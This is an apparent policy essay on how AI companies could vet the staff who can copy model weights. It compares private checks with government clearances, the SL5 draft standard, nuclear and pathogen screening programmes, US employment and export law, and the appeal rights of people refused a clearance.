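A company knows far more than a background investigator about what its employees do at work. Its systems can record who opened a file, who copied it and who asked for access they did not need. Just Security recommends that AI companies also log what staff type into internal models and what the models produce, because a model can generate controlled information that is not in any stored file.

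The Alfozan case shows what such logs might contain. According to NDTV, a court filing alleges that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. A log of the tool could have shown such searches, which would not appear in any travel or banking database, though it is unclear whether OpenAI noticed them before his arrest.

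Managers also see things that logs don't record, such as the bad experiences at work that preceded some of the espionage cases EASI Consult discussed. A manager would probably know about a humiliating demotion years before a government investigator asked about it.

The companies have been hiring people to make use of this information. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) cites figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks recruitment, showing that Anthropic had recruited for 33 insider-threat jobs in 2026, up from 14 the year before, and OpenAI for 22, up from nine. OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator mentions logs, digital forensics, access records, public information and interviews as possible evidence, and requires a US security clearance. The clearance would let the investigator receive a classified warning if an agency chose to share it, but not look up colleagues in federal files.

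Company records also have gaps. They don't show a photograph of a screen taken with a personal phone, or a conversation at dinner. They can be wrong, too. Badge records showed Ding entering an office in California while he was in China. Border records would have exposed the trick, but Google had no access to them.

Government agencies also monitor their staff's activity on classified computers, so a company's logs give it an advantage over a background investigator but not over the government as an employer.

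### The engineer with parents in Shenzhen

The invented engineer reported all her foreign ties on her questionnaire. To see how much anyone could have found without her help, suppose she had reported none.

| Fact | Federal investigator | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Her parents live in Shenzhen | Probably, from her immigration file | Only if she says so |
| She calls them every week | Only if she or someone who knows her says so | Only if she says so |
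| She visits every other year | Yes, from border records | Perhaps, from leave requests |
| Her father worked for a state-owned telecoms company | Perhaps, from intelligence files | Only if she says so |
| She owns half a flat there | Probably only if she says so | Only if she says so |
| She owns a house in California | Yes, from property records | Yes, from property records |
| She and her husband have $300,000 in savings | Hers, from her bank, with her consent | Only if she shows bank statements |
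| Her husband has no foreign ties | Partly, from federal records on him | Only their word |

The flat is hard for either of them to find. American taxpayers must report large foreign bank accounts, but generally not a foreign home that they own directly and do not rent out.

The government's databases therefore give it a smaller advantage than one might expect. Her closeness to her parents mattered most in her case, and an investigator would learn about it mainly from her and her friends. The visits would at least prompt an investigator to ask whom she was visiting, while a company might know only that she took three weeks off in the spring.

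The government's advantage is much greater if someone in her life works for a foreign intelligence service. Suppose she lists the former classmate who now works for the Shenzhen city government. A company could search for his name online and on sanctions lists, and would learn that he is a civil servant or find nothing at all. A federal agency might have a file on him, perhaps because he had approached another American engineer the year before. Only the agency could tell that the contact was important, even if she gave the company the same honest answer.

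A company could not detect some disqualifying conditions unless the employee confessed or an agency shared what it knew. Under Guideline B, it could not establish that counterintelligence information makes an employee's access too risky, or that an employee's friend is a suspected foreign agent. Under Guideline C, it would not know whether a dual citizen had used her US passport at the border. Under Guideline A, it could discover sabotage of its own systems, but would have little chance of finding out that an employee had spied on somebody else.

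One of the rewritten criteria has the same weakness. It covers close relationships with people whose job is to obtain AI technology for a foreign government, and such people rarely admit it. A company could apply this criterion only when the other person was careless or did this work openly.

A search that finds nothing also means less when a company does it. A clean federal search means that several agencies that look for spies have no record of the applicant, while a company's search shows only that the applicant has no convictions in a few counties and pays their bills. Neither result proves that the applicant is not a spy. Walter Kendall Myers spied for Cuba for 30 years while holding clearances.

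### Why a company cannot simply have its staff cleared

If the engineer works only on commercial models, a company cannot leave the investigation to the government by asking it to clear her. She has no need to see classified information, and no agency has a reason to sponsor her.

The company would also need its own clearance, called a facility clearance. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and officials examine whether foreign owners could control the business. Under federal rules, a cleared company must keep requests for employee clearances to a minimum and may not build up a pool of cleared people in case they become useful. Clearing everyone who can copy the weights as a precaution is close to what this rule forbids.

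Companies with classified contracts can get some of their staff cleared, and might be tempted to give only those people access to model weights. This would exclude their foreign colleagues, since non-citizens cannot hold clearances. The company would also learn little about the people it gave access to, because the government tells it whether a person is eligible but keeps the investigation file.

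### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has designed a substitute that a company could run by itself. The design appears in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft that Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published in March 2026. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a 2024 RAND report's term for protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

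The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Its contributors include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though according to the acknowledgements, being listed does not necessarily mean endorsement.

Under the draft, a company gives every post one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. SenL-1 is ordinary corporate access. SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills out a "Private SF-86", named after the federal questionnaire, which the company checks against sources that private employers can lawfully use. The requirements then become stricter:

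| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months | A non-disclosure agreement and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel; needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
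| SenL-5 | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

A separate framework document contains the detailed definitions and the criteria for judging what the checks find.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the five levels as "the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs". The claim is plausible, since few lawful checks seem to be missing, but the checks feasible for a company are limited. A SenL-3 employee must report foreign contacts, but the people it is most important to catch won't report theirs. The Private SF-86 asks much the same questions as the government's form, but without the usual threat of prosecution for lying. Screening a custodian every 13 months mostly means searching the same limited sources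 again.

The draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and lists as an open question whether it is enough, or whether companies need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Two other open questions are how to screen non-citizens and overseas staff to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring is practical in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. The question about non-citizens is important for companies with many foreign employees.

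Private vetting is almost certainly not enough against the adversary the draft describes. A service with $1 billion to spend could prepare a recruit to pass two interviews and a credit check, and Cuba got a recruit through federal vetting with much less money. The draft seems to assume that some bad custodians will get through. It requires at least two authorised people to be present in the most restricted areas, and two people to approve critical operations on the weights. It justifies the approval rule partly by the limits of private vetting.

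### What the government has offered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave agencies a way to help companies with vetting. It told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with willing companies by 3 October to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, protecting data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

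"May" means an agency could have met the deadline without vetting anyone. Companies can also decline, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* points out. Agencies must carry out the memorandum within existing law and budgets, so it does not by itself give private employers access to bank reports or FBI records.

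There is little public evidence of what has followed. According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times in late November 2026 that it ran strict personnel vetting, but it could have been doing so without government help. Agencies may have begun to help without announcing it, since the memorandum does not require them to publish their partnerships. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the government do more, through a national programme to reach SL5 that would cover personnel security as well as hardware, software and buildings.

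The least intrusive help would be general warnings like those the Senate Intelligence Committee's pilot would provide. An agency could tell companies that a certain recruitment programme was a front, and staff could then recognise an invitation from it. Such warnings require no file on any employee, but the engineer's company would not learn from them that her classmate was an intelligence officer.

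Just Security suggests that the government keep sensitive counterintelligence information to itself and send companies only a recommendation about access. In the engineer's case, the company would send her name and role to an agency, with her consent. The agency would search its files, then either reply that it had no objection or advise against giving her access.

A government recommendation would fill the largest gap in what a company can find out. But the company could not tell whether a negative recommendation was based on strong evidence or on mistaking the person for someone with the same name, and few executives would dare to ignore it. An administration could also use the procedure against people it disliked. President Trump has already ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of lawyers and political opponents, and a private recommendation to an employer would attract less attention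 than a presidential order.

### Nuclear plants and dangerous pathogens

The federal government already checks some private employees who never see classified information. Two of its programmes, described here as of 2025, divide the work between government and employer very differently.

At nuclear power plants, the employer decides who may enter protected areas without an escort. The Atomic Energy Act requires plant operators to fingerprint anyone seeking this access. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission passes the prints to the FBI, and the operator receives the person's criminal record. The operator also checks identity, past jobs, credit and references and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues then watch for worrying behaviour. Before the operator makes a refusal final, the worker can correct or explain the FBI record. The operator may not refuse someone solely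 because of an arrest that ended in acquittal.

The government decides which scientists may work with listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. Under a 2002 law on bioterrorism, a laboratory submits the names of people who need access. The FBI then searches criminal, immigration, national security and other federal databases to see whether any of these people fall into certain categories. Some categories bar people automatically, such as those for unlawful drug users and people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Others are based on suspicion, such as the one for people a federal agency reasonably suspects of being agents of a foreign power. The health or agriculture department then tells the laboratory whether each person may have access, but the law does not require it to give the laboratory a reason.

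A database search cannot find a danger that no agency has recorded. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist who worked with anthrax, had mailed the letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the most dangerous biological agents have also had to assess whether their staff are suitable and keep watching for problems, much as nuclear operators do.

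The nuclear check would be of little use to an AI company. The engineer has no criminal record, and neither do most people who steal trade secrets, so the FBI would usually have nothing to report. The operator's power to decide is useful only because the operator has other information to consider.

The pathogen check is a better fit for the 100 or so people who can copy the weights. The engineer's parents, flat and weekly calls would not count against her, and she would fail only if she fell into a listed category. One category covers people "reasonably suspected" of things a company can't discover for itself. That is a higher bar than the doubt rule, under which having family in Shenzhen can be enough to deny a clearance. The company could judge her conduct at work from its own records, which no agency has.

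AI companies could not adopt this arrangement by themselves. The pathogen programme is based on a statute that sets out what the FBI must search for and what a department must do with the results. A presidential memorandum about voluntary partnerships is a weak substitute for such a statute. Congress would have to decide which AI jobs to cover.

It would also have to decide how to treat nationality. The pathogen law bars citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. It does not bar Chinese citizens as such, so a Chinese researcher on a work visa could pass. But if he arrived last year, he has had little time to appear in American files, and a clean result would be weaker evidence about him than about a colleague who grew up in the United States.

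## What the law lets an employer ask and act on

Congress decided by statute which people laboratories must keep away from anthrax. No such statute covers an AI company that vets staff by its own criteria, so ordinary employment law applies to what it asks and how it uses the answers. An employer can break the law by making a judgement about a person that the government could lawfully make. The fifth premise of the case for company vetting, that the law allows a company to act on what it finds, is therefore only partly true.

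Suppose a company in San Francisco wants to put three questions to the 100 people who can copy its model weights:

- Where are your parents citizens?
- Have you taken money from a foreign government in the last five years?
- Do you belong to a group that campaigns for the open release of AI models?

The federal questionnaire covers much the same ground as the first two.

### Asking about parents

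Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 employees from refusing to hire someone, firing them or giving them worse conditions because of national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, counts where a person's ancestors came from as part of national origin. Title VII does not ban asking applicants about their parents. But if a company asked and then rejected an engineer with parents in Shenzhen, she could use the form containing the question as evidence of discrimination in court.

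The company might reply that it was worried about coercion, not her ancestry. Those are different concerns, but under the text in EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (1964) she only has to show that national origin was "a motivating factor", even if the company had other reasons too. If the company had deliberately excluded people with Chinese parents, it could not use business necessity as a defense. The statute does let an employer require a particular national origin where this is "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of the business, but courts read that exception narrowly, and the company would struggle to show that nobody with Chinese parents can keep confidential files secure.

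Asking everyone about relatives abroad, and counting them against everyone equally, would still exclude far more immigrants than other people. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The company would have to show that the practice was related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an employee could win by pointing to a method the company refused to adopt that would serve the same purpose with less effect on immigrants. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights is an obvious candidate. President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate impact cases low priority, but employees can still sue.

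Moving the engineer to another team, even on the same pay, became riskier for the company in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled for a St. Louis police sergeant who said her department had transferred her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. The Court held that she needed to show only some harm from the transfer, not significant harm.

Title VII also has a national security exception, which lets an employer refuse to hire or dismiss someone who does not meet a security requirement for the position. The requirement must be part of a security programme in effect "under any statute of the United States or any Executive order of the President". The EEOC's regulation on national origin, reproduced in FindLaw's *The national security exception*, refers back to this text.

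A defence contractor can use the exception. If an adjudicator refuses the engineer a clearance because of her parents, the contractor may refuse her the classified job. An AI company that refused her a commercial job under the same guideline could not use the exception, because it would be enforcing its own programme, even one copied word for word from the government's. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that offers companies help with vetting, does not change this, because it is voluntary and sets no requirement for anyone's job. A statute like the pathogen law probably would bring the company within the exception.

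It is safer for the company to ask an employee whether anyone has asked them for protected information, or threatened them or someone close to them to get it, than to ask about their parents. The company can ask the colleague with parents in Cleveland the same question, and a "yes" from either employee is worth investigating.

### Asking about foreign money

No employment law treats a payment from a foreign government as a protected characteristic, so the second question is easier to defend. In *Stealth Stealing*, testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) points out that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military. (Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage.) Asking directly at least forces the employee to disclose the salary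 or lie about it, and the company can dismiss an employee for lying.

The wording is much too broad, though. A German who received a student grant, an Israeli paid as a conscript and a Chinese researcher who taught at a state university would all have to answer yes, while most of their American-born colleagues would answer no. A company that counted "yes" against people would largely be sorting them by national origin, and could face a disparate impact claim.

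The question is also too narrow, since it would have missed Linwei Ding's job at Rongshu, a private start-up. A safer and more useful question would be whether anyone else has paid the employee, or promised to, for work in AI or for information about the company's technology.

Lyons wants Congress to go further and make it a crime to knowingly accept money or other benefits from organisations the government has designated as part of foreign economic espionage. The offence would target payment, "not association, not membership, not speech", and he argues that it would give companies a reason to dismiss people who belong to such programmes. Companies hardly need another reason, because most employees in California work at will, meaning that the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid, and hiding a paid job in the same field is a good reason. The public list of designated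 organisations might help companies more than the new offence, because they could ask about each organisation by name.

### Asking about politics

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers, so in much of the United States a company is freer than a federal agency to reject someone for their politics. California's Labor Code, however, forbids employers from having any policy "controlling or directing, or tending to control or direct" employees' political activities or affiliations, or from threatening dismissal to influence them.

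California's Supreme Court held in 1979, in a case about a telephone company's treatment of gay workers, that political activity includes promoting a cause as well as supporting a party or candidate. Campaigning for the open release of AI models very probably qualifies, since such a campaign tries to persuade legislators, among others. Even a polite question about membership in a group that campaigns for open release could tend to control employees' affiliations, because employees who know they could lose access to the weights for belonging have a reason to leave.

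A company could find some support in older law. In 1955 the same court refused to enforce an arbitrator's award reinstating a Communist Party member at an antibiotics maker. The majority reasoned that the party was committed to sabotage. Title VII still contains an exception for action against members of the Communist Party of the United States, though it does not mention the Chinese Communist Party. But the 1955 ruling depended on treating the party as a conspiracy rather than a political movement, so it might help a company whose employee had joined a group that publishes stolen weights but would not help against an employee whose group writes to senators.

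The company can legitimately worry that someone who believes in releasing AI models openly might release the company's models without permission. It can ask directly whether that person has ever copied or published an employer's protected files without permission, or helped someone else do so. Someone who campaigns for open release but follows the rules can truthfully say no. The company should still not punish lawful reports of danger, which whistleblower law protects separately.

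### Background reports and lie detectors

When a company pays an outside firm to check the answers, both federal and California rules apply. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the company to tell the employee, in a separate document, that it may obtain a report, and to get the employee's written permission. Before rejecting or dismissing anyone because of the report, the company must give them a copy of it and a description of their rights.

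Congress included an exception for national security investigations. It lets a federal agency delay giving the person the report if the agency's head makes certain written findings, such as that disclosure would endanger someone or obstruct an official investigation. Only federal agencies can use the exception, so an AI company with the same concerns cannot delay the report.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) covers reports on a person's character, reputation or way of life. The company must describe the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written consent and offer them a copy of the report, whether or not it plans to reject them. A person who wins an individual suit can recover at least $10,000.

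Both laws require less of an employer that suspects someone of misconduct. Under ICRAA, an employer that orders a report because of such a suspicion need not disclose the inquiry in advance. Under federal law, an employer that acts against someone after an outside firm investigates misconduct usually has to give them only a summary, which need not name the sources. Companies also have more freedom when their own staff interview an employee and the employee's references, because these rules mainly concern reports from outside firms. But if the staff search public records such as court files, California normally requires the company to give the employee copies.

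The rules on lie detectors are stricter. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a test. The Act exempts government employers and lets some federal agencies test contractors' staff who do secret work.

A private employer may ask an employee to take a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, such as one from theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to what was lost and the employer reasonably suspects them. The employer must explain its grounds in writing beforehand. The examiner may not ask about political beliefs, and the employer may not dismiss someone solely because of the result or a refusal. A company that had just found a recorder in its conference room might therefore be able to ask a suspect to take a test. It could not test everyone with access to its model weights each year as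 a routine check.

### Export law and employees' own citizenship

None of the three questions covers the employee's own citizenship, but export law may require the company to find it out. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". If an American engineer explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in the same US office, the law treats this as an export to China, which may require a government licence.

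The colleague counts as a foreign person only if he is not a US citizen, permanent resident, refugee or asylee. If he is a foreign person, whether the company needs a licence to share technology with him depends on the technology and his nationality. According to Just Security, exceptions in the main commercial rules let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person and includes his résumé, and he must stay off the controlled work until the government answers. US policy is to refuse licences to share military technology with Chinese nationals.

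Companies manage this with a written technology control plan. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. At an AI company, such a plan might keep a Chinese researcher out of tests that try to draw weapons-related information from a model but let him do other work on the model.

Immigration law limits how far a company can go beyond these requirements. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* bars employers with more than three staff from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring or dismissal against US citizens, most people who recently became permanent residents, refugees or asylees. It makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the discrimination, but not where only the company's own security policy does.

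A French engineer on a work visa is not in any of the protected groups. He can still sue under Title VII if the company rejects him because of his French origin, but the Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII does not prohibit discrimination based on citizenship itself. Several courts have also let non-citizens sue private employers under a Reconstruction-era civil rights statute.

The people export law treats as foreign are therefore nearly the same people immigration law does not protect from citizenship discrimination. A company that follows the export rules exactly will seldom break the ban on that discrimination. A company breaks the ban when it also treats permanent residents or refugees as foreign.

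### Employers who read too much into export law

Several large companies have made that mistake. Between August 2015 and December 2016, Honda Aircraft published at least 25 job advertisements open only to citizens or, in some cases, to citizens and permanent residents. The Justice Department concluded that Honda had misunderstood the export rules, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $44,626 penalty.

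General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 after the Justice Department found that it had made permanent residents show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work, although export law gives them the same access as citizens. The department also found that the company had combined its export check with the check of every new employee's permission to work in the United States, which led it to demand unnecessary documents from non-citizens.

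The department's biggest case ended without a ruling on its merits. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, alleging that the company had refused for more than three years to consider refugees and asylees for jobs. SpaceX denied wrongdoing and said that export laws put "strict limitations on who it can employ", according to Fox Business' *DOJ seeks to drop immigration case against Musk’s SpaceX*. The department asked to drop the case after President Trump returned to office, when Musk was working for the administration. A judge dismissed it for good on 24 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*.

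The dismissal does not show that SpaceX read the law correctly. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the two main sets of export rules contain no hiring requirements. The rules restrict what an employee may see without a licence. In January 2026 the department closed a complaint against a staffing company that had committed to training its staff with a fact sheet on export controls.

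The government now also takes action against employers that discriminate against US workers. In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement with OpenAI over such discrimination. An AI company therefore has to avoid both favouring visa holders and excluding refugees.

The guidance suggests that, to ask about citizenship safely, the company should ask only people whose jobs involve controlled technology, tell them why, and keep the answers separate from its work authorization records. Most of them would need to answer only one yes-or-no question: are you a US citizen or national, permanent resident, refugee or asylee? Only those who answer no need to say which country they come from.

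### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that briefly restricted its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Letters of this type require one company to get a licence for something the general rules may not list. This one expressly included deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

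Lutnick did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It considered the flaw minor but complied, which cut off its foreign staff as well as its customers.

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes as novel the department's claim that access to a model is an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, yet his letter applied equally to Canadians. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The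 department's case is perhaps stronger for Anthropic's staff than for its customers, since some staff can access the code and weights as well as the model's answers.

Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. This was odd because Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. On paper, a French engineer at Anthropic could use the more dangerous version without a licence but still needed one for the safer version. Four days later, the department lifted all the controls after a review of the security concerns, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

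Vetting could not have kept the foreign staff at work during those two weeks, because the letter applied to them based on their legal status rather than their conduct. It also did not cover some people who might have worried a security officer. Anthropic described the order as covering foreign "nationals", but export law uses a narrower term, "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents. The same letter sent to OpenAI would not have applied to Abdulrahman Alfozan, who held a green card.

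With a technology control plan, the company would at least have known which employees the order covered, though not that the order was coming. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) contrasts the episode with older export controls, whose published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, let companies work out their duties in advance.

### Whether Congress should override California's rules

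Lyons believes that state law is protecting spies. He argues that California's ICRAA in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A candidate working for a foreign intelligence service could learn from the report what the company knew about him and which of his contacts had attracted attention. Lyons wants Congress to override the statute and give technology companies federal authority to run such checks.

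Just Security makes a narrower proposal, under which Congress would override only the procedural requirements of ICRAA and similar state laws, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. This would suit the 100 people who can copy the weights better than a rule for the whole technology industry, which might let employers compile secret files on staff such as receptionists.

The first reason to keep California's rules is that background reports can contain mistakes. Investigators confuse people with the same name, and a former colleague may repeat gossip or settle a score. The engineer with parents in Shenzhen could explain that her father's old employer makes telephone exchanges, or that she has never met the official whose name resembles her classmate's, but only if she knows what the report contains. If she doesn't, one firm's error might count against her with one employer after another.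 Immigrants would be most exposed to such errors because their records are harder to check, and Lyons himself warns Congress to target the Chinese state and not the Chinese people.

He also overstates how much the statute prevents. A company can ask its employees about outside work, interview their references, monitor its own systems and, once it suspects someone of misconduct, order a report without telling them first. ICRAA mainly hinders detailed outside inquiries into people nobody yet suspects.

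Overriding ICRAA would not give Lyons what he wants, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would still require the company to hand over a copy of the report before refusing anyone because of it. Congress would have to change that law as well. It could do so by extending the rule for misconduct investigations, which gives the employee a summary without the sources, to reports on people in the most sensitive roles. That would protect an informant and still give an innocent engineer a summary to respond to. Neither proposal would make it lawful to ask about her parents, because neither changes Title VII.

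## Reasons, hearing and appeal: what a refused employee can contest

A summary of the evidence helps a refused employee only if someone with power over the decision has to consider her reply. Defence contractors' staff have had that protection since 1960, but an AI company's employees have it only if the company chooses to offer it.

### What a contractor's employee receives

Before refusing a clearance to the engineer with parents in Shenzhen, the government must send her a statement of reasons, which sets out each allegation in as much detail as national security permits. Under the Department of Defense directive, she has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each allegation, and must request a hearing in that answer if she wants one. If she misses the deadline, the hearings office can close the case and have any existing clearance revoked.

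If nobody requests a hearing, an administrative judge decides the case from written material. The government's lawyer must send the employee all the relevant material that could have come up at a hearing, and she has 30 days to respond. If there is a hearing, it usually takes place near her home or work. She can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's witnesses. The government can use its background investigation report only if a witness authenticates it and it meets the federal rules of evidence.

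The judge then gives a written decision, which either side can appeal within 15 days. The appeal board accepts no new evidence. DOHA, the hearings office, publishes appeal rulings that cover contractors of the Pentagon and more than 30 other departments and agencies. Immigrants who need a Limited Access Authorization have the same rights.

The procedure can be slow. Jones's *DOHA Hearings* describes a software engineer who testified by video and lost in January 2026, 266 days after she received her statement of reasons in May 2025. A government shutdown accounted for 43 of those days. An employee who loses cannot reapply for a year. Recovering lost pay requires winning and also proving that the Pentagon was grossly negligent, and employees cannot recover legal fees even if they win.

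These rights protect the clearance, not the job. The National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors* notes that an employer may reassign or dismiss a person who loses a clearance. An employer can also end the case early, because the proceedings normally stop once the person no longer needs access. If a contractor moves the engineer to unclassified work before her hearing begins, she may lose her chance to answer the allegations. She can keep the case going if the government has suspended an existing clearance and she asks in writing.

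### The engineer who lost his profession

The case of William Greene did much to shape these rules. Greene was an aeronautical engineer who had risen from junior draftsman to general manager of a company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. In 1951 a military board revoked his clearance, alleging that in the 1940s he had associated with communists, visited Russian embassy officials and attended a dinner given by a communist front organisation.

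At a hearing in January 1952, Greene explained that the suspect friends were his ex-wife's and that he had gone to the embassy to sell the company's products. Company executives confirmed the reason for the embassy visits. A review board then cleared him for Secret work.

Fifteen months later, without holding a hearing, the Secretary of the Navy wrote to Greene's employer and told it to keep him away from Navy secrets. The company's contract required it to comply, and it dismissed him. When the company asked to discuss the matter, the Navy replied that this would "serve no useful purpose". Greene had earned $18,000 a year, and the best job he could find afterward, as an architectural draftsman, paid $4,400.

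He got another hearing in 1954, a year after losing his job. The board relied on statements by informants he could not question, decided against him and refused to give him detailed findings. He learned almost two years later that the board had also doubted his honesty as a witness.

The Supreme Court ruled for him in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959, reproduced by FindLaw). Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, that person must see the evidence and have a chance to show that it is untrue, because informants may misremember or act out of malice.

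The actual holding was much narrower. The Pentagon could not take away someone's job without letting him confront his accusers, because neither the President nor Congress had explicitly authorised it to do so. The Court did not decide whether such an authorisation would be constitutional. Justice Tom Clark, dissenting, argued that nobody except the President has a constitutional right to government secrets, so Greene had lost no right. Justice John Harlan answered that the dispute was about the procedure, not about whether Greene was entitled to the secrets. Harlan seems right, since someone with no right to a post can still fairly complain about losing it through an error he had no chance to correct.

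President Eisenhower gave the missing authorisation in February 1960 in Executive Order 10865, which also required most of the safeguards that Greene had lacked. The order lets officials use a statement from someone the applicant cannot question in a few situations, such as when the informant gathers intelligence and naming them would do substantial harm. The applicant then gets a summary, and only the head of the department can refuse the clearance, after personally reviewing the case. The head can also skip the whole procedure if national security requires it, but cannot delegate that decision.

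### Where the rights run out

A contractor's employee who loses the appeal can rarely get a court to reconsider the decision. The leading case concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because he had been convicted of assault and illegal possession of a gun, and had not disclosed two earlier convictions. It then dismissed him, since every job at the base was sensitive.

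In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board that reviews federal dismissals could check whether Egan's job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper steps, but not whether the Navy had been right to refuse him. The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction of behaviour, and that an outside body without expertise cannot judge how much risk is acceptable. It added that a refusal may have nothing to do with conduct, and gave the example of close relatives living in a hostile country, a situation similar to that of the engineer with parents in Shenzhen.

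*Egan* interpreted a statute about federal employment, but Fisher (2009) complains in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that officials often cite it for much larger claims about presidential power. Some courts also read it broadly. In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a suit by Kelli-Ann Reilly, an FBI financial analyst for 26 years. She alleges that the bureau suspended her clearance after she told a supervisor that the 2020 election had involved irregularities. The judge called the allegations "profoundly troubling" but ruled that he had no jurisdiction (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used*, 2026). Other courts will hear claims that they can decide without reassessing the security judgement, and the appeal over Mark Zaid's clearance may clarify which claims qualify.

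Most government employees also have weaker rights than contractors' staff. Another order, from 1995, guarantees them written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal to a panel with at least two members from outside the security field. It does not guarantee cross-examination. The Pentagon's own civilian and military staff have traditionally received only a recommendation from a judge, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD Clarifies Changes to Security Clearance Due Process Procedures for Certain Groups* (2025).

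The Pentagon has recently changed these arrangements more than once. It let DCSA, its main investigating agency, hold hearings before final decisions, then stopped them in June 2026. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026) explains that an investigating agency could not legally hold the hearings as well. According to JAG Defense, a law firm, the hearings office must now review the cases that DCSA decided, including those the applicants won. The directive for contractors does not cover access to the most restricted programmes. An Air Force memo has moved appeals about some of these programmes to a process without hearings, and Federal News Network (2026) reports that this applies to contractors too.

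### The employee at an AI company

Suppose the engineer works for an AI company instead, and it revokes her access to the model weights without warning. If she is employed at will, the company does not have to tell her why, and it can move or dismiss her. She also has no earlier decisions to compare with her own. California lets employees inspect many of their personnel records, but not records of an investigation into a possible crime, and a company would probably classify its records of a suspected theft of weights that way.

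In court, however, she may be better off than a contractor's employee. If she has evidence that the company acted because of her Chinese ancestry or because she reported a danger, a judge can require the company to produce its documents and explain its decision. *Egan* does not protect a private employer's own opinion of its staff. But she has to sue over an unlawful reason, so if the company simply confused her with another engineer, she may have no claim. And if her contract requires arbitration, the arbitrator's decision may never become public.

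### What a company could offer

A company could close much of this gap by itself. The time limits in the last column are suggestions.

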